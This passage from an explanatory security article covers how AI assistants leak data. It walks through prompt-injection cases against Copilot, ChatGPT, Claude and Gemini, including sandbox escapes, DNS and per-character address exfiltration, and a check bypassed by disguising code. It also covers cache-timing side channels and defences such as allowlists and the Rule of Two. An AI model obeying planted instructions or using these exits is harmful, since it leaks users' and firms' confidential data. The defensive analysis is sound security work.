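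Requiring a person's approval, as Salesforce now does for risky actions in Slack, is easier to add. It works best when the employee can see what the agent is about to post and to whom. It slows the agent down, and someone who approves dozens of routine messages a day may stop reading them. It also wouldn't have stopped the image requests in ForcedLeak and SalesBleed, which the browser made automatically.

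Narrow permissions don't protect the data that the task needs. In Mandiant's test, the testers' login key worked much like one of Hardy's capabilities, because it identified a destination and carried the right to write there. The testers were entitled to give the assistant this key, and the assistant used it to hand over the company's code. Credential vaults, which keep login keys away from the model, and labels that restrict where data may go address parts of this problem.

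## How does data get out past the exit controls?

A deceived assistant that has collected private data still has to get it to the attacker. When a purchasing clerk uses Copilot, her firm's firewall is little help, because it usually handles only an encrypted connection between her laptop and Microsoft. That connection looks much the same whether Copilot is summarising a contract or leaking it to an attacker.

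Stolen data can get past the firewall in two ways. The request that carries it can start on the provider's computers and never cross the firm's network. Or it can start on the clerk's laptop and go to a domain that the firm trusts, such as Bing, which then contacts the attacker. Some firms decrypt and inspect their employees' web traffic, so they could in principle find a password inside a request to Bing. They would have to pick it out from a great many ordinary requests, and they would still miss any request that starts on the provider's computers.

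There are four known ways for data to get out. A browser or one of the provider's servers can load a web address that contains the data. Code written by the model can send the data from a sandbox, the isolated environment where the code runs. The model can upload the data to the attacker's account on a trusted service. It can also write the data in a shared place, such as a calendar, where the attacker can read it.

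### Bing and the saved files

In June 2026, the security company Varonis described an attack on Copilot's enterprise search page in *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026). The victim had to click a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address, so phishing filters had no reason to block it. The address included a search query written by the attacker. Copilot treated the query as instructions, searched the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into the address of an image. A subject line alone can be valuable, because many services put one-time login codes there.

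Microsoft had two controls that should have stopped the image from loading. One converted any HTML (the code browsers use to lay out pages) in Copilot's answer into harmless plain text. But it ran only after Copilot had finished writing, and the page displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so the browser requested the image as soon as its address appeared. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

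The other control was the list of domains from which the browser may load images, which EchoLeak had bypassed through Teams. The list included Bing but not the attacker's server. When someone searches Bing using an image's web address, Bing's servers fetch the image. So the browser contacted Bing, as the list allowed, and Bing contacted the attacker's server with the email title in the address.

Both weaknesses were already known in web security. Taler advises developers to neutralise HTML when displaying it, and to treat any allowlisted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible exit. The second check is difficult because the fetching function may belong to a different product team from the one that maintains the allowlist.

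Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, according to Taler. The flaw's public record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), gives it a score of 6.5 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak. SearchLeak's score is lower partly because it needed a click.

Cato AI Labs (formerly Aim Labs) then found a way to get data out through Bing that needed no click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes it as one of three attacks that each start with an email. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts, and that Microsoft's protections against planted instructions did not stop them.

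In the first ReLeak attack, Copilot put confidential information into an image address, and Bing fetched that address. The researchers reported their findings to Microsoft between late July and late August, after Varonis had announced that SearchLeak was fixed. Microsoft's fix had evidently left a way to send data out through Bing, which may or may not have used the same Bing function.

In the second attack, Copilot created a file containing a web address with the stolen data in it, and Microsoft's own background systems later visited that address, so the answer did not need to contain an image. The researchers made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services, and the data could leave even after the chat had ended. The general news site Pravda.ru reports in *Ваш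 рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* ("Your work AI silently forwards secrets") that in Cato's tests the requests arrived one to eight minutes after the chat, although nobody had opened the file.

This delay makes the theft harder to notice. In SearchLeak, the clerk's browser made a request to Bing that her firm could have logged, but her laptop made no such request with the saved file, and she might have shut it before the data left. The browser's list of permitted domains had no effect either, because no browser was involved.

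In 2025, the security company Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack that extracted data without passing it through the user's machine. The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers material for reports. The user had connected the agent to a Gmail account and asked it to research recent mail. One email contained hidden instructions, which led the agent to collect personal details from the mailbox and open a web address containing those details. The agent's browsing tool ran in OpenAI's cloud, so the request went from there to the attacker, and a firm inspecting all traffic on its own network would not have found it.

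Inspection can also fail when an attack begins on the employee's machine. The Next Web notes that Taler had earlier used a similar one-click method, called Reprompt, against the consumer version of Copilot. The link contained only the first instruction, and the attacker's server sent the rest later. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that security tools on the user's device couldn't detect the theft because the opening prompt didn't reveal what the attacker would take.

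### Code that should have no internet access

Language models are poor at arithmetic on long tables, so when someone asks Copilot to analyse a spreadsheet, it writes a short Python program, which runs in a sandbox on Microsoft's machines. Since an outsider's text may influence what the program does, the sandbox shouldn't be able to contact the internet.

In ReLeak's third attack, the program sent confidential data straight to an outside server. According to Punto Informatico, Microsoft had documented that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. A firm that read the documentation would reasonably have ruled out this exit, and it had no easy way to check. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 8.6.

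Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes a much longer route out of the same kind of sandbox. This time the network block worked. The researcher, Ori Lahav, found that programs in the sandbox couldn't look up domain names or reach any outside server, and that a local proxy rejected every request. He got past a safety check on the code by disguising it as a routine computing task. He then gained full administrator rights inside the sandbox, because an ordinary program could edit a script that the administrator account was running, but he still couldn't send anything out.

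The sandbox was a container, a sealed-off part of a larger computer called the host. One of the host's services, meant to store settings for downloading software, accepted requests from inside the container without a password. It didn't check the names it received, so Lahav could make it write files elsewhere on the host and eventually run his own code there, again with administrator rights.

Microsoft had blocked internet access for the sandbox but not for the host, the machine running it, which needed to download software and communicate with the rest of Microsoft's cloud. The sandbox and the host also shared a storage folder, so data could pass from the sandbox to the host and then out to the internet.

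At first this exposed only the files that Copilot had sent to the sandbox, such as an uploaded spreadsheet. Lahav later realised that the attacker could also send text back. In the resulting attack, called ChatMate, an employee uploads a Word document with hidden instructions and asks Copilot to fill it in. The instructions make Copilot run the malicious code and treat its output as further requests. The attacker can then ask Copilot a series of questions and read its full answers, using the employee's access to mail, files and chats. This lets data from outside the sandbox leave through it.

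Microsoft had fixed the flaw before Rubrik recorded its demonstration, so the recording simulates the connection to the attacker. Rubrik says everything else in it is real. Lahav reports that he had previously sent uploaded documents out through the host's network, which makes the simulated connection a smaller gap in the evidence. Microsoft paid him $48,000 for the finding and scored the flaw 8.8.

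ChatGPT's sandbox had a different opening, which the security company Check Point described in 2026. The sandbox blocked ordinary internet connections but could still use the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into numerical addresses. When a program looks up a name for the first time, the request travels through other servers to one run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data as part of the name, even though the sandbox never connects to the attacker's server.

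A full domain name can have up to 253 characters. Suppose 200 of them carry data and each can be one of 32 symbols, which makes 5 bits per character:

200 × 5 = 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes

One lookup would be more than enough for a password. A contract of 10,000 bytes would take 80 lookups, which a program can make in seconds. Check Point found that the attacker could also send commands back through the replies. The attack began with a malicious prompt, which a user might paste in or which might be built into a customised version of ChatGPT.

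Engineers easily overlook DNS as an exit because name lookups seem like routine infrastructure. Microsoft had closed this exit in the sandbox that Lahav attacked. SalesBleed, the attack on Salesforce's agents, may have used the same kind of channel from an employee's browser. A sandbox that doesn't need the internet can do without DNS. If it needs a few approved sites, its operator can supply their addresses and refuse every other lookup.

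### The attacker's account on an approved service

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work on a folder of files. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's own, and Anthropic restricts which domains the code can contact. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that this restriction had a large exception because the allowlist included Anthropic's own API, which accepts file uploads.

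In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential documents and a file with hidden instructions. The instructions contained the attacker's API key, a code that identifies the customer account behind a request. Claude used this key to upload a document to Anthropic's servers, which processed the upload as usual and stored the document in the attacker's account, where the attacker could download it.

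Cowork's code runs on the user's computer, so this upload did cross the firm's network. The firewall could have examined the connection to Anthropic, but a firm has to allow such connections to use Cowork. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had described the same exit in the sandbox of Claude's web version.

Mandiant's test with GitHub depended on the same oversight, an allowlist that approved a service without checking whose account received the data. Attackers may be able to send data to any service where a stranger can open an account and store files, including the storage and code-sharing sites that firms use every day.

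A better rule would cover the account as well as the domain. For Cowork, a small program outside the model's control could replace the key in each request with the user's own. The model might still obey the attacker, but the document would go to the user's account. This works less well when people have good reasons to use other accounts, such as when a firm shares files with a client through the client's storage.

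### A calendar event

In the Google Calendar attack that Miggo Security found, Gemini summarised the employee's private meetings in a calendar event that the attacker could read, so the data got out without Gemini sending the attacker a web request.

Filters for web addresses don't help here, because the event needn't contain one. Blocking the sandbox's network doesn't help either. The event may hold a summary of a whole week's meetings, so the attacker doesn't have to get the data out in pieces. The same is true of the support ticket in the Supabase example.

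The relevant control limits who can read what the assistant writes. Google could make the software create every such event as private, or ask the employee before sharing it. A more exact rule would let people open an event only if they can also see the sources of its contents. For example, if a summary draws on a meeting that only three people may see, no one else could open the event that contains it. The software would then have to record where the summary came from, which an ordinary calendar doesn't need to do.

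Making the assistant read-only closes this exit completely. But the clerk then has to create her own meetings, answer her own tickets and post her own messages, which are some of the jobs vendors sell agents to do.

### How much can one request carry?

OpenAI responded to ShadowLeak by preventing ChatGPT from altering web addresses. The agent could still open an address it found in an email, but it couldn't add a password to the end. In January 2026, Radware published ZombieAgent, an attack that got around this restriction without altering any address.

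The attacker prepared 37 complete addresses, one for each letter of the alphabet, one for each digit and one for a space. To send out a word, the agent opened the address for each character in turn. The addresses contained nothing secret, but the attacker's server recorded which ones the agent requested and in what order.

If an agent can choose among N addresses, each request carries at most log₂ N bits of information. For ZombieAgent this gives

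log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits

so a 16-character password took 16 requests and carried about 83 bits. The method lost the difference between capital and small letters, although an attacker could prepare more addresses to keep it. With one address for every pair of characters, 37 × 37 = 1,369 in all, the same password would take eight requests. With only two addresses it would take 84, if the agent encoded the password efficiently.

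Most secrets that give access to something else are short. At one character per request, a six-digit login code takes six requests, while a contract of 10,000 characters takes 10,000, which would be slow and conspicuous. Limiting the number of pages an agent may open therefore protects long documents fairly well but does little for passwords. A firm gains more by keeping passwords and login codes out of the assistant's reach.

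Splitting data can also help an attacker get past the scanners that many firms use to catch what look like complete passwords or keys in outgoing traffic. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent would send a secret in pieces. The agent automatically previewed web pages and could make its own web requests. In each run, a user asked it to summarise a page containing planted instructions to send a secret from the agent's context to the researchers' server, either whole or in four parts.

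The agent contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in none of 120 runs with clean pages. Its final answer to the user was harmless in 95% of the successful attacks, so a safety check of the answers alone would have missed nearly all of these attacks.

| | Secret sent whole | Secret sent in four parts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent contacted the attacker's server | 99% | 77% |
| First request contained sensitive data | 96.7% | 26.3% |

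The values in the first row are averages over the study's eight settings for each method. Splitting made the attack less reliable, probably because the agent had to follow longer instructions and keep count of the parts. Lan and colleagues present the drop in the second row as a gain in stealth. But they counted any fragment of the secret as sensitive data, so the drop may be partly due to the agent often sending the wrong thing.

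Two other details make the result hard to interpret. Lan and colleagues report that at least one of the first three requests contained sensitive data in 15.8% of the split runs, but that the first request alone did in 26.3%. By their definition, the first figure can't be lower than the second. They also define a measure of how often all four parts arrived but give no result for it. The study shows that an agent can be made to send data in several requests, but not how often the attacker gets the whole secret.

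Each defence was tested in 30 runs, all using the undivided secret and one kind of planted instruction. Telling the agent never to follow instructions from web content reduced successful attacks from 100% to 67%. Putting tags around the outside text made no difference on its own, and combining the two defences reduced the rate to 57%. An allowlist of domains stopped every attack, even though the agent tried to send the secret each time.

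Content filters also let nothing through, but the evidence for them is weaker. One filter blocked addresses containing suspicious words, including "collect", and the study's sample requests contained that very word. Another looked for random-looking text by measuring its Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the i-th distinct character's share of the text. Random keys use many different characters, so they score higher than ordinary words, which repeat a few. The filter blocked any value that was longer than ten characters and had an entropy above 4.0.

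A text of n characters can score at most log₂ n, which it reaches if no character repeats. A 16-character password therefore scores no more than 4.0, and the filter would let it through whole. The 20-character key that Lan and colleagues use as an example scores about 3.8 and would also pass. A four-character fragment is too short for the filter to examine.

The study nevertheless records no leaks with this filter, because the agent never tried to send anything in those runs. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values while the filter was active. That is hard to believe unless the model received a message about the filter, and their description of the filter doesn't mention one.

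The experiment used one small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, with the secret placed directly in its context to make the attack easy, so the percentages can't be applied to Copilot or ChatGPT. The allowlist's advantage should carry over better because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers can still use a trusted site that forwards requests, as they did with Bing and Teams in the attacks on Copilot.

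### Claude's rule for web addresses

Anthropic limits the addresses that Claude can open with its web fetch tool, which retrieves pages for developers' applications. Claude can fetch an address only if the user supplied it or it appeared in the results of an earlier search or fetch. The software enforces this rule, so Claude can't break it even if instructions in an email persuade it to try.

The rule stops the simplest form of theft. If an email tells Claude to open an address with the clerk's password at the end, the software blocks the request because the complete address has never appeared before. ShadowLeak would have failed for the same reason. Claude can still do ordinary research by following links from one page to another.

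That freedom turned out in 2026 to leave a gap, because Claude may follow links on a page it has already fetched. An attacker can publish a page with a separate link for every letter and digit, each leading to another page with a fresh set of links. Claude can then spell out a password by choosing which links to follow. Every address passes the check because it appeared on an earlier page. As with ZombieAgent, the choice of address carries the secret, and a page with 37 links lets Claude send about 5.2 bits per fetch.

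Anthropic could close the gap by accepting only addresses from the user or a search engine. Claude then could not follow a link from a supplier's home page to its price list unless the clerk copied it in. Limiting the number of fetches from one site would be less disruptive, but leaking a six-digit code takes only six fetches. The provider could also answer from a stored copy of each page, so that the attacker's server receives no request, but the stored prices may be out of date.

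In its documentation, Anthropic warns developers about using the tool where Claude handles untrusted text together with sensitive data, and recommends trusted environments or data that isn't sensitive. That advice is sensible given what an address rule can do, but the clerk's question about her supplier meets neither condition.

### Exits and failed controls

Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have repaired the specific flaws that researchers reported in their products. Cato researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, explain why new flaws keep appearing: "As Copilot gains more ways to act, that familiar weakness gains more ways out". In nearly every case below, the control covered only one machine, one kind of traffic or one property of the destination, and the data left in a way the control did not check.

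| Exit | Control | Why the control failed |
|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak: image loaded through Bing | Conversion of HTML to plain text; list of domains for images | The browser loaded the image before the conversion; Bing was on the list and fetched the attacker's address |
| ReLeak: image loaded through Bing | List of domains for images | The list covered the browser's request to Bing, not Bing's request to the attacker |
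| ReLeak: address in a saved file | List of domains for images | Microsoft's background systems made the request, without a browser |
| ShadowLeak: page opened by ChatGPT's agent | The firm's firewall | The request started in OpenAI's cloud |
| ReLeak: code in Copilot's sandbox | Block on outgoing traffic | The researchers found ways around the block |
| ChatMate: code that escaped Copilot's sandbox | Block on outgoing traffic | The block covered the sandbox, but the host was online |
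| ChatGPT's sandbox: DNS lookups | Block on ordinary internet connections | Name lookups still reached the attacker's domain |
| Claude Cowork: upload to Anthropic's API | Allowlist of domains | The domain was approved, but the account belonged to the attacker |
| Gemini: new calendar event | Check of the employee's permissions | She was allowed to create the event, and the attacker could read it |
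| ZombieAgent: one address per character | Ban on altering addresses | The choice of address carried the data |
| Claude's web fetch: links on the attacker's page | Ban on addresses not seen before | The attacker's page supplied every address in advance |

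## What risks come from sharing the provider's computers?

Most of the leaks described so far began with text that fooled a model. A firm can also lose information to a stranger who never sends it any text, if that stranger rents the same machines. The chips that answer the purchasing clerk's questions also work for other customers in the same fraction of a second, and their work for her can affect what those customers observe.

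### How one model serves many customers

A large model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, take up much of the memory of an expensive accelerator chip, usually a GPU (graphics processing unit). Loading a separate copy for each customer would waste that memory, so the provider loads the model once and runs everyone's requests through it. A program called the scheduler divides the work into short steps. In one step, the chip might process part of the clerk's context and generate the next token of each answer for twenty other people.

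The model doesn't mix these texts, because each calculation uses the tokens of only one request, provided the serving software keeps track of which data belongs to which request. That data includes intermediate results called keys and values, which the model stores for every token it reads so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each word of the answer. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts their size at roughly 1 MB per token. A context of 10,000 tokens would then need about 10 GB, on a chip that might have 80 GB for the model and all its users.

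Customers share the chip, its memory, the scheduler and often the stored results. In *From Models to Services*, a survey of 120 studies, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) note that the optimisations that make these services cheaper also let one customer's requests interfere with another's. Providers also keep logs for billing and repairs, and many firms' requests may go into the same logging system. A mistake in that system's access rules could expose whole prompts, whereas interference on the chip usually reveals only hints.

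### The prompt cache

Many requests begin with the same words. An assistant puts the same instructions before every question, and someone who asks a second question about a long contract usually sends the whole contract again. The results stored for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two requests with the same opening produce the same results for that opening. A prompt cache keeps these results and reuses them up to the first word that differs.

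The delay before the first token of an answer is roughly

T ≈ a + b(n − c)

where n is the number of tokens in the prompt, c is the number of opening tokens already in the cache, b is the time needed to process one token, and a covers everything else, such as the network. (For very long prompts, the time per token also rises.)

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, measured a saving of about 68 milliseconds for 1,024 cached tokens on one type of GPU. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a fixed delay of 100 milliseconds, this gives

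Nothing cached: 100 + 4 × 68 = 372 milliseconds

First 3,072 tokens cached: 100 + 68 = 168 milliseconds

Suppose a lawyer pastes a confidential merger agreement into an AI service. Someone who has obtained an early draft can check whether anyone is working on the deal by sending its first 3,072 tokens to the same service. If the answer starts after 168 milliseconds, somebody else has probably sent that text recently. Security specialists call this kind of leak a side channel because the information comes from a by-product of the computation, here the response time, and not from the answer itself.

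The attack works only if the lawyer and the attacker share a cache. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that this can happen because the serving software looks up stored results by the text alone, without linking them to the customer who sent it. The attacker must also match the text from its first token. In an office assistant, the provider's and the firm's instructions come before the question, so a stranger would also need an exact copy of those instructions. The entries expire after about five minutes to 24 hours, according to the providers' descriptions that Sun and Xiao cite.

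### An audit of seventeen providers

Gu, Li and colleagues tested commercial services for this weakness in September and early October 2024 (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They used separate accounts for the victim and the attacker. The victim's account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. The attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and measured the delay before the first token. For comparison, they also timed new random prompts, which no cache could contain. They collected 250 timings of each kind.

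Network delays vary a lot, so one fast reply proves little. The researchers compared the two sets of timings with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between them:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

F_hit(t) is the share of replies that arrived within time t when the opening might have been cached, and F_miss(t) is the same share for the new prompts. If 80% of replies to the possibly cached prompts and 30% of replies to the new ones arrived within 0.3 seconds, D would be at least 0.5. The test then gives the probability of a gap at least this large if caching had no effect. Gu and colleagues reported caching only when this probability was below one in 100 million, so false alarms were very unlikely. Each test cost at most about $8.

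The researchers detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of those shared a cache between customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared cached results only within one customer organisation, as both companies' documentation said.

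The test can miss a cache, however. DeepSeek's replies stated how many tokens had come from its cache, but the researchers found no difference in the timings. (DeepSeek kept a separate cache for each user.)

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service. A common remedy is a salt, an extra value that the software includes when it looks up stored text. If each customer has a different salt, the same contract from two customers gets two separate cache entries. Sun and Xiao report that commercial services now limit their caches to an organisation, workspace or account.

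### Customers who share a login key

Separate caches work only if the provider can tell its customers apart. OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models through one interface, sends all its users' requests under its own login key by default, so the provider treats thousands of unrelated users as one customer.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether users could share a cache at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. All three kept accounts separate when called directly, but two unrelated users could share a cache at each of them when going through OpenRouter. At Groq, the hit rate was 100%, and replies included the number of tokens read from the cache, so an attacker wouldn't need to time anything. At Fireworks, the evidence was a small but consistent difference in timing, with averages of 0.386 seconds for text another user had sent and 0.428 seconds for new text. At OpenAI,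 only 4.8% of requests hit the other user's entries.

The separation returned when users gave OpenRouter their own provider keys. Fahey writes that OpenRouter acknowledged his report but did not respond after he invited its staff to look at the code.

*KeyPooling* (2026) examined five gateways and found that requests crossed between customers only when the gateway sent them through the same pool of keys. If gateways are chained, the second can overwrite the marker the first used to keep customers apart. The clerk's firm might depend on a gateway like OpenRouter without knowing it, if a small vendor built the firm's assistant on one. The firm would have to ask the vendor who owns the key used for its requests.

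### Recovering a prompt that nobody has guessed

Gu and colleagues could confirm a guess about a long text but couldn't recover an unknown one. A single extra cached token saves too little time to measure reliably, and one wrong token makes every later guess fail. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's own guess enters the cache and makes the next attempt fast even if the guess was wrong.

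Wu and colleagues got further by watching the order in which replies arrived. Their attack, PromptPeek, targets SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. To save work, SGLang's scheduler can give priority to the waiting requests that share the longest opening with something in the cache. The attacker submits several guesses for the next token alongside requests that are deliberately wrong. If a guess is correct, it is answered early, and the attacker moves on to the next token. A language model on the attacker's own computer suggests likely continuations, so more than 90% of the tokens took fewer than ten guesses.

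In tests with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the attack recovered prompts fully or partly 95% of the time without any background knowledge. Of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts, it recovered 56 completely and 102 in part. It did better when the attacker knew the template, as another user of the same application would. In one example, the attacker learned a user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 guesses. The guess count excludes the attack's deliberately wrong requests, so a real attack would send more requests than that.

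Unusual words were the main obstacle to the attack. The token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. In *OptiLeak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reduced this obstacle by training the guessing model on text from the victim's field, with extra weight on the words that were hardest to predict, which are often sensitive ones such as symptoms or financial terms. Their best result was on financial questions, where the attack needed about a twelfth as many requests per token as it did using a model without this training.

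Both studies ran on the researchers' own systems. On a public cloud, the attacker's request might go to a different machine from the victim's and not reach the cache the victim used. Wu and colleagues leave that problem to future work, though some services send similar requests to the same machine to make better use of the cache.

### Busy servers and disguised replies

Other customers' traffic can also obscure the timing. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured this on a server with real users. The gap in response time between cached and uncached replies was 0.78 standard deviations with ordinary traffic and fell to 0.21 when two programs sent a constant stream of extra requests. Adding more programs made no clear difference. Tests on quiet servers therefore tend to overstate the danger of simple timing attacks.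 Two small trials on SGLang were inconclusive.

Sun and Xiao's method is less sensitive to traffic. When the chip skips work for a cached text, every request waiting behind it finishes earlier. The attacker surrounds his test request with short requests of his own and counts the processing steps they take. The researchers replayed recorded traffic at up to half the server's capacity and tested texts of at least 256 tokens. With one attempt per text, the attack's detection rate for cached texts exceeded its false-alarm rate by at least 98 percentage points.

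| Attack | What it reveals | What it needs besides a shared cache |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Whether someone sent a known opening | A long opening, since accuracy fell to chance for very short ones |
| Wu and colleagues | An unknown prompt, token by token | Results that stay in memory, visible signs of reuse, and freedom to send many requests |
| Wang and colleagues | The same, with fewer guesses | The same, plus knowledge of the victim's field |
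| Sun and Xiao | Whether someone sent a known text | A short burst of requests that no other customer's request interrupts |

As one defence, Gu and colleagues suggest delaying the reply to a cached request so that it looks uncached. Sun and Xiao's attack defeats this because requests queued behind the cached one still finish early. Random delays would work only if they were at least about ten times as long as the time saved by caching. Sun and Xiao also prove that any speed a customer gains from other customers' text reveals information about that text. To prevent any leak, a provider must separate the caches or keep the whole benefit for itself as lower computing costs.

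Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to reduce performance only slightly, since different users seldom send the same long opening. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found a larger effect. In one collection of chats, the reuse rate was 25% between users and only 7% within one user's own requests. Full separation increased the delay before the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% with a 13-billion-parameter model, and by 8.3% to 38.9% with a 70-billion-parameter one. At worst, the clerk would wait 417 milliseconds instead of 300. The added delay is minor for her firm, but a provider with millions of users also has to pay for the extra computing.

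### Topics that show through encryption

An eavesdropper who shares no machine with the clerk can also learn something from timing. He might run her internet connection or sit on the same café Wi-Fi. Assistants usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but preserves its length, apart from a constant:

size of encrypted piece = size of original piece + C

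In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much the sizes and timing of these pieces reveal. They had a language model generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic alone, and tested them on wordings held back from training.

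The best classifiers scored above 98% for 17 of the models, on a measure that combines how many target conversations they found with how many of their alarms were correct. They scored 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models, possibly because those services send more tokens in each piece.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimate what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they project that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of these conversations with no false alarms. This projection is uncertain because the study had fewer than 12,000 background questions, too few to measure a false alarm rate as low as one in 100,000. Even that rate would make half the alarms wrong for an eavesdropper who catches 10% of the target conversations, because that eavesdropper finds only one for every 100,000 others.

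The attack reveals only a conversation's topic, and only if the eavesdropper has trained for that topic. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used the lengths of individual tokens to reconstruct 29% of assistants' answers. Providers can add random padding, send several tokens together or insert dummy pieces. McDonald and Bar Or found that each measure helps but none fully protects the user. They worked with providers on the initial countermeasures.

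### When the walls fail

A shared cache leaks hints about other customers' text even when the software works as designed. If the isolation between customers fails, one customer may get another's text. Serving software splits the stored keys and values into blocks and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. *BlockJack* (2026) describes an attack that corrupts this table so that the attacker's request uses another customer's blocks, and the model answers the attacker with that customer's context available to it. In a second version, the victim's request uses blocks supplied by the attacker, which quietly lowers the quality of the victim's answers.

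The researchers made the attack work on seven models. They also tested it with Rowhammer, a technique that accesses one row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The attack is much harder than timing a reply because the attacker has to predict which blocks the victim's data will occupy. To guard against the attack, the software can check the table before using it, and the provider can keep customers who don't trust each other on separate machines.

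Providers also need to isolate customers' own code. Many cloud services run it in containers, which share the host machine's operating system, so a flaw that lets code escape its container can expose any other customers on that host. The potential damage from an escape like Rubrik's ChatMate attack depends on what else the host holds. A virtual machine provides stronger isolation because it has its own operating system, and a host that serves only one customer has no others to expose.

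Isolation can also fail between the agents of a single firm. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported that researchers needed only one edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's AI platform, and that a compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. A project normally belongs to one customer, so this is not a leak between companies. But a firm might keep its purchasing agent and its personnel agent in one project and assume that each can access only its own data. Putting them in separate projects would be safer, as would restricting permission to edit any agent as tightly as access to the most sensitive one.

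### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data on its way to the provider and on the provider's disks, but a chip has to decrypt the data to work on it. An administrator with full control of the machine could normally read the data then. With confidential computing, the processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory, so other customers' programs and the operator's own software can't read it.

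The customer also needs proof that the protected area is genuine, which a procedure called attestation provides. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key built into the chip. The customer's device sends the data only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches that of the expected software. The data is encrypted so that only the protected area can decrypt it.

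Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices, combines attestation with two other measures. Apple publishes the software images that the machines run, so outside experts can inspect the software that a fingerprint identifies. The service is also stateless, meaning it keeps no user data after it answers a request, so a badly protected log would have much less to expose.

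The protected mode now slows models only modestly. Zhou and colleagues cite tests on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs in which it slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%, and large models with long texts hardly at all. Purely cryptographic methods, which compute on data without decrypting it, are still far slower. One took about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model, so a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours.

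Customers can use confidential computing only if the provider offers it and lets them check the attestation. The hardware has also had its own side-channel flaws. Memory encryption doesn't separate customers whose requests go to the same serving program inside one protected area. If that program shares a prompt cache among customers, fast replies will still reveal the lawyer's contract. The lengths of the encrypted pieces will still hint at the topic.

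This protection doesn't stop planted instructions. Suppose the clerk's firm moves its assistant to a confidential service, and a stranger emails her the kind of message that worked in EchoLeak. Her question, the contract and the stranger's email all travel encrypted to the protected area, where the hardware decrypts them so the model can read them. The attestation is valid because the right software is running on a genuine chip. The fingerprint covers that software but not the email, which arrives later as data. The model can still follow the instructions in the email because it has no boundary between instructions and data, and encrypting its memory doesn't add one.

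If the model follows the instructions in the email, part of the contract can still leak through an image address in its answer, even though the answer stayed encrypted until it reached the clerk's laptop and no administrator or other customer sharing the computer saw the contract.

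## Can a system be safe even when its model is fooled?

Engineers can assume that a model will sometimes obey a stranger's email, and they can design the rest of the system to limit the damage. Ordinary software enforces these limits and applies the same rules however persuasive the email is. Filters and training still help, but attackers who adapt can beat most of these defenses, so the safety of the data shouldn't depend on them.

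### The Agents Rule of Two

The simplest such limit is a design rule that the company Meta published in October 2025. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises developers to let an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state (alter or delete something) or communicate externally

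Meta credits Willison's lethal trifecta as an inspiration for its rule, but the rule's third property is broader. An agent that reads suppliers' emails and updates their bank details, with no way to contact anyone outside the firm, passes Willison's test but fails Meta's, because the payment records are a sensitive system and the agent can change them. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, published by the security company Sophos, describes Meta's rule as a generalisation of Willison's.

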